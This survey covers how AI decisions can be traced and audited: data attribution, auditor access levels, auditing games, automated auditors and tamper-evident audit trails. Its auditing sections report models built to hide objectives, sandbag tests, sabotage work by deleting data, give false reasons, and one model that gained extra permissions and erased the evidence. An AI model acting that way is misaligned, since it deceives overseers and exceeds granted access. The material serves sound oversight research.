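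Repetition also makes tracing harder. If 50 websites repeat the same false claim, removing any one of them from the training data may not change the output, although removing all 50 would. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how small models learn grammar, acknowledges that influence scores may miss such groups. Retraining without a single document would miss them too, so whoever orders the test has to choose the right group of documents to remove.

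Training is also partly random. The weights start from random values and the data arrive in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. In an experiment with a small network trained on data about concrete, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that this noise hid the effect of leaving out a single example. Predicted and actual effects were almost uncorrelated until the researchers averaged over many training runs.

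*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. The estimate then applies to one specific model rather than to the average of all the models the same data could have produced. This suits a legal dispute, where the complaint is about an existing model, but the method works only if the developer recorded the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

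### Affordable estimates and how well they do

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so for the bank's network of 1.6 million weights it has about 2.6 trillion entries. A common shortcut, K-FAC, ignores interactions between layers and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients that reach its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million.

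Other methods simplify the calculation further to reduce computation. TRAK uses random projection to compress the gradients into shorter lists of numbers, then averages the results over several models. TracIn doesn't use the Hessian. For each copy of the model that the developer saved during training, it checks whether a training step on the example would also have lowered the loss on the output in question.

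To test such estimates, researchers remove random parts of the training data, retrain the model, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 is again a perfect score. Some researchers reuse each other's retraining results to save computing time. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a test against 100 published runs of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, each trained on half of the data.

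Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, achieved near-perfect scores on this kind of test. It calculates influence exactly, without the approximations above, by working backwards through every step of the training run. When they removed random sets of 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they trained to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

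MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every output, and each pass takes about as much computation as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced this computation by measuring combinations of outputs and estimating the individual ones from them. With the same number of passes, their estimates were better than those of the available alternatives on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights. Neither paper applied the exact method to the pre-training of a large commercial model, where even one backward pass would take a huge amount of computation.

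Even when a method scores well on random removals, its top-ranked examples may not be the ones a person would consider responsible for an output. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this with the methods that need less computation. They trained small language models twice, once on a full collection of text and once without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as those mentioning both Warsaw and Poland. For each fact that only the model trained on the full collection had learned, they examined the ten sentences with the highest influence scores. With the best method, at most 26% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact when the models were trained on Wikipedia, and at most 35% when they were trained on another collection. On Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences found by K-FAC mentioned only one half, for instance Paris but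 not France.

The methods did better on some grammatical patterns, with up to 86% of the top ten sentences containing the pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% did. Many of the sentences without the pattern were still indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself".

Removing the sentences that seem to teach a fact had a surprisingly small effect. On the Wikipedia facts, accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points from 20.5%, partly because the change also helped the model get some other facts right. Evidently, models can often answer without those sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each version only once, so results for large models may differ. They still warn that influence scores could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

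### Training a model to name its source

Instead of estimating sources afterwards, a developer can train a model to report them. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, gave each training dataset a tag and showed the model every example in two versions. One was the ordinary question and answer. The other had a special debugging marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The training procedure minimised

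*L* = *L*(ordinary) + *β* *L*(debug)

where *β* sets how much the tagged version counts. Users who ask a question normally get only an answer, but a developer who adds the marker gets the tag as well.

Mo and colleagues tried this on two 8-billion-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B, with five datasets on subjects that included medicine, made-up authors and harmful requests. On new questions from these datasets, the models gave the right tag 95.89% and 95.68% of the time on average. They could also learn finer tags, such as one for each of 199 made-up authors. A developer can also use the tags to block a source. When the developer put a dataset's tag before a question, the models refused almost all questions from that dataset and answered nearly all others.

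These rates show that the model can match a question to the dataset it resembles, but not that it can identify what caused its answer. A separate classifier with only 1 billion weights, trained to sort answers by dataset, did slightly better, at 97.95% and 98.57%, without information about how the larger model had produced them. When the answers were single letters, DebugLM kept working while methods that compared answers with the training data failed, but DebugLM could still use the question. The experiments did not include the direct test, which would be to retrain the model without the dataset named in the tag and see whether the answer changes. Without that test, a tag could be plausible but wrong, as Haiku's description of its own arithmetic was.

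Developers must build the method into a model during training, so it cannot help with models already in use. Nobody has shown that it works with millions of overlapping sources. Mo and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags. An outsider would therefore have to trust the developer's tags or check them against the training data.

### What attribution could support in a dispute

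In a copyright case, a newspaper may want to show that the developer copied its article and that the model's output reproduces it. It can show the copying by searching the training data, and the reproduction by comparing the output with the article. Neither step requires estimating how much the article influenced the output. This evidence doesn't settle whether the copying was lawful. Gurioli and colleagues note that US law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use, and that this defence becomes harder to assess when a model can generate work similar to the original.

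For code, a match can also help identify the terms of use. The dataset that Gurioli and colleagues used gives each file an identifier that links it to its source project, the project's history and any automatically detected licence. Influence scores would matter more if courts or companies wanted to pay authors in proportion to their contribution, but Sindlinger and colleagues' results suggest that the less computationally intensive methods are not accurate enough for that.

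Defamation is harder to trace because the false statement may not appear in the training data. Suppose a chatbot claims that a town councillor took bribes. If a search of the data finds the accusation in an old blog post, the developer has a plausible source and can remove it from future training. If the search finds only reports of a bribery trial at which she was a witness, the model may have combined her name with the crime. An influence method might well rank those reports highly, but the journalists who wrote them said nothing false. The councillor's case would then depend on the developer's conduct, such as how it tested the chatbot and responded to her complaint.

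When a model gives a harmful answer, such as a dangerous dose of a medicine, attribution can help the developer find the cause. A tag or an influence score can point to a suspect dataset, and the developer can check it by retraining the model without that dataset. This is practical if the dataset was used in post-training, because the developer can repeat just that stage. For pre-training data, an expert might run the test on smaller models instead. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites research which found that training data tend to affect small and large models in similar ways, though a court would need evidence that this held for the answer in dispute.

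The refused loan applicant is in a better position than these people, because the bank's network is small enough to retrain in minutes on an ordinary computer. Suppose the bank discovers that one branch recorded its customers' debts wrongly. The ombudsman could ask the bank to train the network 20 times with that branch's loans and 20 times without them, using different random starting weights. If the applicant fails in 18 of the 20 runs with the faulty records and passes in 18 of the 20 without them, the ombudsman has good evidence that the faulty records contributed to her refusal, even though nobody can read the reason in the weights.

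## What an auditor can establish at each level of access

To test the faulty branch records, the ombudsman had to have the bank retrain its network with its own data and code. An auditor who may only submit applications and read the decisions can't run that test. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish levels of access by what the developer lets an auditor see and do:

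- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs to the system and observe its outputs.
- White-box access adds the weights, the gradients, the activations (the numbers the model computes internally for a given input) and permission to train the model further.
- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

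With grey-box access, the auditor sees a little of a model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. As far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading commercial models had worked mainly with black-box access.

### Black-box access

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 applications at random from the bank's files and submits them to the network. A failure is any refusal of someone who meets every condition in the bank's written lending policy, and the auditor finds none. If the network fails on a share *p* of all applications, the probability of 3,000 results without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

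*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If an auditor sends 3,000 queries and sees no failures, the auditor can rule out a true failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures at such a rate. The auditor cannot rule out lower rates, so a bank that handles 100,000 applications a year might still wrongly refuse about 100 people. For *n* queries without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million queries.

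The calculation also assumes that the queries are independent and come from the same population as the applications the bank will receive. If the bank starts lending to students, who do not appear in its old files, the 3,000 results provide no evidence about them. Even within the same population, a low overall rate can hide a consistent injustice. Suppose the network refuses everyone who works for a certain small employer, and one applicant in 20,000 works there. There is an 86% chance that the sample contains none of these people.

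Auditors can improve on random sampling by choosing revealing inputs, such as the paired applications that differ only in the address. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers will catch more violations at the same false-alarm rate. But the choice still depends on what the auditor thinks to try. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger.

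Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, so the auditor has to decide in advance what to presume. Suppose the bank must keep its refusal rates for men and women, *r*₁ and *r*₂, within two percentage points of each other. It complies if

|*r*₁ − *r*₂| − 0.02 ≤ 0

The auditor submits 1,500 applications from each group, and the network refuses 30% of the men and 34% of the women. The standard error of the four-point gap is about 1.7 points, so chance could explain why the gap is larger than two points. This is too little evidence to show whether the bank complies, so the bank passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and is not cleared if the auditor presumes that it does not. Under the presumption of non-compliance, even identical refusal rates would not clear the bank with samples this small. The bank therefore benefits from releasing little data if it is presumed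 to comply, and plenty if it is not.

A black-box audit can establish that a violation exists and estimate how common it is, but it cannot identify which component caused the violation. If a bank's chatbot refuses to discuss a loan, the auditor can't tell whether the language model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The auditor also can't learn whether anyone at the bank knew about the problem.

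### White-box access

Gradients let an auditor search for failures instead of finding them by chance. The gradient of the bank network's score shows which small changes to an application would lower the score fastest. The auditor can start from an applicant who narrowly passes and look for a change that ought to help her, such as a higher income, but leads to a refusal. Submitting the altered application easily confirms any failure found this way.

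This search is harder with language models because an auditor can't change a word by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues describe one alternative, which is to change the model's activations directly. Some failures are easier to find this way because the activations represent concepts more abstractly than the input does. An auditor can be more confident in a model that withstands such changes than in one that has only withstood awkward prompts. But a failure found this way may not correspond to any text that a user could type.

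Further training can uncover abilities that safety training has hidden. Researchers have found that training a language model on a small number of harmful examples can largely undo its safety training. An auditor who does this learns what the model could do if someone stole its weights or the developer let customers train it.

White-box access can also provide some evidence that a behaviour is absent. In one of Casper and colleagues' examples, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which the answers don't differ. An auditor who can see the model's activations can also train classifiers to detect the user's politics from them. If the classifiers all fail, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might succeed.

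What an auditor can learn with access to a model's internals depends on the available tools. Circuit tracing, for example, gave its developers satisfying insight into only a minority of prompts. Some limits would remain even with better tools, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, no practical inspection can find certain planted behaviours.

Developers often object that outsiders given access to a model's weights might leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors can run any analysis on the developer's servers without copying the model. Developers could also give auditors a mock model and dataset for writing tests, then run those tests on the real ones. Or auditors could work in a secure room at the company. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300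 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Nobody has yet built an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for thorough audits, because some seemingly harmless internal numbers would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

### Outside-the-box access

An auditor with full access to the weights still can't tell from them who approved the cut-off score or what the bank knew at the time, but can learn this from documents and staff. Suppose an internal test showed that the network wrongly refused farmers, and the head of credit risk put it into service anyway. The weights would not show either fact, but a forum judging the bank's conduct would want both. Casper and colleagues also expect the prospect of such scrutiny to discourage developers from taking such risks.

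Cen and Alur give an example from Facebook. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in users' feeds gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The weighting amplified emotional posts, and the company's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula in 2017 could have asked the company to justify the weight without having to interpret a neural network, though predicting the effect on misinformation would have been harder.

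Documents also help an auditor target other tests and run them with less effort. If the bank's own report covers salaried applicants thoroughly, the auditor can use the 3,000 queries on the self-employed. Code and settings from the developer can save weeks of work for an auditor who wants to train the model further.

An auditor with only outside-the-box access can't establish how the finished system behaves. Cen and Alur point out that the same data or training procedure can produce many different models, which may vary in accuracy and fairness. An auditor who finds few farmers in the bank's loan records has reason to suspect that the network treats farmers badly, but must test the network to find out.

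### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box access is insufficient is compatible with Cen and Alur's claim that it is the minimum every auditor needs. Cen and Alur write that black-box access "is not sufficient for every context", and they accept that it cannot show a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. They also cite Casper and colleagues for the point that deeper access can better show how to correct a fault. Casper and colleagues count queries among the things that white-box access allows.

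Cen and Alur defend black-box access because it provides evidence about the actual system. They compare it to crash-testing a car, and they compare access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also being able to inspect every part. Black-box access also needs fewer resources, reveals fewer trade secrets and lets an auditor use one standard test on many systems. Cen and Alur think access to the entire development process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors can't design a new procedure for every system. But Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit has to be rigorous, and they think secure facilities and contracts can deal with the risk to secrets. When Google lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues reject this claim as unsubstantiated.

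Black-box results are sure to reflect how a system would behave in practice only if the auditor queries the same version that customers use and the system does not respond differently to tests. Volkswagen's customers drove the same models that regulators tested, but the cars behaved differently during tests. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to behavior in practice, though they list resistance to manipulation among the problems that their framework leaves open.

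The access an auditor of the bank needs depends on the complaint. Paired queries are enough to find out whether an address affects the score. The auditor needs the bank's documents to find out why it adopted the network, and also needs the weights if there is reason to suspect a hidden trigger. Diakopoulos (2026) also concludes, in *Auditing AI Behavior*, that access has to match the scope of the audit, and adds that an auditor may need access to several companies. For example, if the bank built its loan software on another company's model and does not have the weights, it can't give the auditor access to them.

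### Explanations that misdescribe the decision

An auditor with few permissions might ask a language model why it refused an applicant. The model will usually answer, but it produces the answer in a separate computation after the decision. Developers train models to write text that people find convincing, and this training doesn't require an explanation to draw on the computation that led to the decision. Haiku, for instance, gave a false account of how it did arithmetic.

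*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model can make accurate decisions while giving false reasons for them. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy learned a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some copies also learned to give the true rule as their reason, some to give no reason, and the rest to cite a false rule based entirely on facts that played no part in the decision. For example, a copy might decide according to whether a log was switched on but confidently explain its decision by the tools available. All the copies the researchers kept, including those that gave false reasons, followed their hidden rules at least 95% of the time.

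The researchers then had an automated auditor predict each copy's decisions on new cases from ten examples. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool for examining the model's internals. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools raised prediction accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

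Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what such tools can add. Let *I* be the information that a tool's output provides about a new decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the examples and the explanation. Even the best possible auditor can gain at most

√(*I*/2)

in accuracy from the tool. If the model has already given its true rule, *I* is close to zero and looking inside adds almost nothing. An auditor who doesn't allow for this may credit a white-box tool with a discovery that a plain question would have produced. The experiment used simple rules and a model with only 2 billion weights, which should have made the tools' task easier.

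Explanations from separate software can also be unfaithful, as Rudin objected. Casper and colleagues add that many methods that explain a decision by altering the input fail to identify its cause. People can also manipulate explanation methods to make a harmful decision look acceptable.

An auditor can catch some false explanations with queries alone. If a bank's model outputs an applicant's rent as the reason for rejecting her application, the auditor can resubmit the application with lower rents. If the model rejects it at every plausible rent, the stated reason was at best incomplete, although the auditor doesn't know the actual reason.

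### Auditing games with human teams

In most audits, nobody knows what the auditor missed. Auditing games avoid this problem because one team hides a flaw for the auditors to find and can then check their answer.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 and that its hidden motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor could easily notice one habit without discovering what connected them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four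 human teams identified the objective.

Auditors did badly in another game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. It involved models that deliberately underperform in tests, which could lead a regulator to underestimate a dangerous system. The UK AI Security Institute organised the game with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on conversations, prompts and classifiers that read the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and accusing all three honest ones.

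The auditors then had up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the honest ones as well. Training was therefore more useful for measuring what the models could do than for proving that one had been underperforming on purpose. The game can't show how often real audits would fail, because it had only one team of auditors and so few models.

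Auditors do better when a model does not hide its flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor, itself a language model, produced about 2,100 test conversations for each version. A human researcher then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five versions correctly using only black-box evidence. The automated auditor's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations usually flagged the sabotage, but its summaries of thousands of conversations left this evidence out. The human auditor was Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so the study tested the company's procedure but not whether an outsider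 could repeat it.

### Automated auditors

Researchers can run an automated auditor on the same game many times and compare its results with different tools, whereas a human team can play only once because it then knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested an automated investigator on the game that Marks and colleagues had designed. A single investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to winning, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access. The researchers had used this game while developing the investigator, so its results elsewhere may be worse.

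For AuditBench, a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was also trained not to disclose it. The automated auditor could make ten guesses about each version and succeeded if one was right. Using only ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

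In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later used the same models to test a tool that makes a model describe its own training. They trained a small set of additional weights that caused about 600 copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, to report those behaviours. An auditor can attach these weights to a new copy and ask it what it has learned.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate | Reported by |
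|---|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| A second model writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | Black-box | 58.0% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Best earlier white-box tool | White-box | 44% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Introspection adapter | White-box | 59% | Shenoy and colleagues |

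The adapter would have a clear lead over the best earlier tool of any kind at the 53% Shenoy and colleagues report, but almost none over the 58.0% Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best black-box tool. In either case, more access did not reliably bring more success. Pushing a model towards honesty made audits less successful, because models often produced false confessions that misled the auditor.

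The low white-box scores were partly due to the auditor. In one case, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a strong clue, since the model had learned to cheat on programming tests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have used the clue, so the low scores do not show that the model's internals held nothing useful. Success also depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from fictional documents describing their behaviour. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had undergone stricter training against confessing.

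The adapters have limits too. In a replica of the model from the game by Marks and colleagues, an adapter brought out 16 of 52 implanted behaviours but never the objective behind them. An auditor also needs the weights of the original model and many altered copies of it. The method works best on behaviours added after the adapter's training. For two behaviours already present in the original model, the share of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%.

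Some of the benchmark's models may be poor tests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the unaltered Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed. If a behaviour seldom appears, an auditor who misses it is hardly at fault. However, the success rates in the table come from the larger Llama models, so this result doesn't show how many of the failed audits were due to the models rather than the auditors.

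All these games use behaviours that researchers deliberately implanted, usually through brief additional training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of language models' behaviour, cautions that it is unclear whether a tool's success in such games carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. Short, narrow training may leave traces that are unusually easy to find, while ordinary training might spread a flaw more thinly through the model.

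Developers already use white-box tools to study behaviour that nobody implanted. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two Anthropic audits that used a natural language autoencoder. In this tool, one model turns activations into a written description and another tries to rebuild the activations from it. The two are trained to make the rebuilt activations close to the originals. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the tool revealed cases in which the model appeared to be reasoning about how its work would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. In the other audit, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The tool described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

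An auditor who saw only Opus 4.8's final answers would have had no sign that it was thinking about grading. But the description is another model's after-the-fact account, and training rewards it for helping to rebuild the activations, which does not guarantee that every statement in it is true. For Mythos Preview, the auditors could at least compare the description with the model's recorded actions.

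## Keeping a record of how a system was built and changed

The auditors of Mythos Preview could compare a tool's description with a record of what the model had done. To judge the refused loan, an ombudsman also needs a record of how the bank came to use its model and what it changed afterwards. Kroll, who had argued in 2018 that inscrutability is a choice, discussed such records in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). He takes tracing a system to mean establishing how it worked, and how and why people made it, well enough to explain its behaviour.

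By this standard, the ombudsman must be able to trace the refusal to version 14, its training loans and the head of credit risk, and must also know why the bank replaced its old rule, started with loans from 2019 and set the cut-off at 500. Nobody can recover these reasons from the weights, so someone has to write them down, preferably at the time.

Kroll drew his requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, then looked for tools that could meet them and identified gaps where no tool could. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) lists a transparent design process and reproducibility among his requirements, and structured logs among his tools. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies traceability broadly, to development and testing, operation, user behaviour,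 and auditing. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, also take a broad view, treating automated decision-making as a process that runs from the system's conception to any investigation of its results and includes the people involved.

### What model cards and system cards leave out

The most common record of a model is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a companion to the datasheet. It describes how developers built the model, what they assumed, which uses they intended and how well the model performs for different groups of people. A system card does the same for a whole product, including the software around the model.

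*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, by Victor Ojewale, Harini Suresh and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, illustrates the limits of such cards with an invented case. A bank buys access to a language model, trains it further on old customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies, and releases it to some customers as BankGPT. The chatbot answers questions about mortgages, but human loan officers still make the decisions. Months later, a customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters tell him the mortgage it recommended does not suit his income and risk profile.

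To investigate the complaint, the bank has to know which version of BankGPT was answering customers that day, what instructions and settings it had, and who had approved it. The supplier's model card describes the model before the bank changed it. Even if the bank wrote its own card, staff would have compiled it by hand for one release, and an engineer might have rewritten the chatbot's instructions a week later. A card also has no standard place for the bank's approvals. The missing facts probably exist, but Ojewale and colleagues expect them to be scattered among configuration files, experiment trackers and emails.

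### An internal audit before release

Collecting evidence during development can fill some of these gaps. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before launch. Unlike most outsiders, these auditors can see the training data and intermediate versions of the model, and they can recommend abandoning the product. Each of the audit's five stages produces documents.

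| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Examine the system's purpose and whom it might harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved, and start listing possible failures | Map of stakeholders, findings from interviews |
| Artifact collection | Check which development documents exist | Checklist, with model cards and datasheets from the product team |
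| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart rating risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's stated principles | Final risk analysis, plan for repairs, design history file, summary report |

US law requires makers of medical devices to document each stage of design, including reviews and changes, in a design history file. Raji and colleagues want an equivalent for algorithms so that a reader can reconstruct the main decisions. For the bank's network, the file might contain the test that showed farmers being wrongly refused and the reply from the head of credit risk.

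Two imaginary products illustrate the audit: a camera that takes a picture when someone smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse. The datasheet for the camera's training pictures shows that only 22.1% are of people over 46, so the auditors can recommend adding more before launch. If the screening tool missed a case, a child could die, and a false alarm could break up a family, so the audit might end the project. These examples show how the documents are used together, but not how often such an audit would catch a fault in a real company.

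Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can become a way of managing the employer's reputation. Auditors who find documents missing may also require the product team to write them afterwards. A justification written for an audit is better than none, but it is weaker evidence of why someone made a choice than a note made at the time. An audit that ends at launch also cannot cover changes the bank makes later.

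### An audit trail from training to complaint

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian propose to keep recording throughout a system's life. Their audit trail is a single time-ordered log that covers both technical events and human decisions:

- During pre-training, the developer records where the data came from, how it was filtered, the training settings and the decision to release the model.
- When a bank selects a model, it records the exact version, the terms of use and the person responsible for the project.
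- During further training and testing, it records the versions of the data, the results, what the tests left out, and who judged the system ready.
- At deployment, it records which version went live, for which customers and with what instructions, settings and filters.
- While the system is in use, it records monitoring results, complaints, repairs and later updates.

Small pieces of software called emitters produce the technical entries. One attached to the training program might write an entry whenever a test finishes, and another might write one whenever an engineer changes the chatbot's instructions. Staff enter three types of decision themselves. An approval authorises a step, a waiver permits an exception to the usual controls, and an attestation is a statement that something is true, such as that the bank has a licence for its data. Each decision includes a name, a reason and any conditions.

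All entries go into a store that accepts additions but is meant to reveal any later change. The entries use common identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can filter the log for entries about BankGPT and put them in order. If a supplier will not show the bank its own log, it can provide a signed reference to an entry, along with a few details that are safe to share, such as a version number. The bank can then link the two logs without seeing the supplier's confidential information.

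Suppose the customer asked BankGPT for advice on 20 May, and filtering the log gives these entries. The entry types come from the paper, but the details are invented.

| Date | Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Approval | Model risk committee approves the supplier's model and the transcripts for training |
| 2 February | Evaluation | Version 5 passes its tests, which covered salaried customers only |
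| 9 February | Approval | Head of digital services approves version 5 for a pilot with salaried customers |
| 10 February | Deployment | Version 5 goes live for the pilot group |
| 4 May | Configuration change | An engineer replaces instruction template 7 with template 8 |
| 11 May | Rollout change | BankGPT opens to all customers |

If the customer is self-employed, the investigators have a strong lead. The bank opened the chatbot to self-employed people nine days before he used it, without testing version 5 on them or approving it for them. The log does not establish that this caused the bad advice, because template 8 could also be responsible, or the model might have given the same advice in February. Ojewale and colleagues write that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not what caused them, so the bank would still have to test both templates and interview the staff.

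The missing approval for 11 May could also mean someone approved the change but forgot to record it. The paper suggests that the format for high-risk uses could require an approval before any deployment. If the bank applied the same rule to changes in who can use the chatbot, software could have blocked the change until someone took responsibility for it.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in Python. It can log a training run after a programmer adds a few lines of code, prompt staff for the details of a decision, and check whether the log has been altered. For conversations, it stores fingerprints of the messages and, optionally, a short preview. This protects customers' privacy, but the bank could not recover BankGPT's advice from a fingerprint, so it would have to keep the conversation elsewhere.

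The program shows that one log can record both technical events and human decisions. The paper reports no trial in a real bank and no measurements of how much delay the logging adds or how much storage it needs, although a busy system could generate millions of entries. It also does not establish whether auditors would use the log well, or whether people behave differently when they know it exists.

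### How a hash chain reveals changes

To make alterations detectable, the program uses a hash function called SHA-256. The function turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before it:

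*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ is the resulting fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses the word "GENESIS" instead. With invented fingerprints of four characters in place of the real 64, a log of three entries might look like this:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
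| 1 | Version 5 approved for salaried customers | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Template 8 replaces template 7 | 7c1e | b04f |
| 3 | BankGPT opened to all customers | b04f | 29da |

If a manager tries to hide the new template by editing entry 2 to read "Template 7 kept", an auditor who recomputes the entry's fingerprint will get 51a8 instead of b04f and know that the entry has changed. The manager could replace b04f with 51a8 in entry 2, but entry 3 would still refer to b04f. Correcting that reference would change entry 3's fingerprint, so in a longer log the manager would also have to recompute every later entry.

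A computer can do this quickly, so a manager who controls the entire file can produce a false log with no broken links. The auditor can detect the forgery only with a copy of the latest fingerprint, 29da, from a source outside the manager's control. The auditor also needs that copy to detect the deletion of entry 3, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that rechecking the chain reveals whether anyone has cut the log short, but the check requires an outside copy. They suggest lodging fingerprints with an external timestamping service, which would provide one.

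A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. The fingerprints would still match if the engineer had entered "Template 7 kept" on 4 May, or had entered nothing. An investigator can catch a false or missing entry only by comparing the log with independent evidence, such as a customer's screenshot or the supplier's own records. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a proposal in which each service that an AI agent contacts signs a receipt and publishes it in encrypted form. If the agent's operator left a call out of its own log, the receipt would expose the omission. Receipts would not reveal events inside the bank, such as an unrecorded meeting at which managers decided to ignore a test.

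### Whether a version number identifies a version

Even an entry made in good faith can be ambiguous if it says only "version 5", because people have to make sure that the label keeps referring to the same thing. A fingerprint computed from the files themselves avoids this problem because it changes whenever the files do. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, the independent researcher Rashid Azarang describes a company whose file fingerprints were all correct even though the release name beside them had been wrong for twelve releases in a row.

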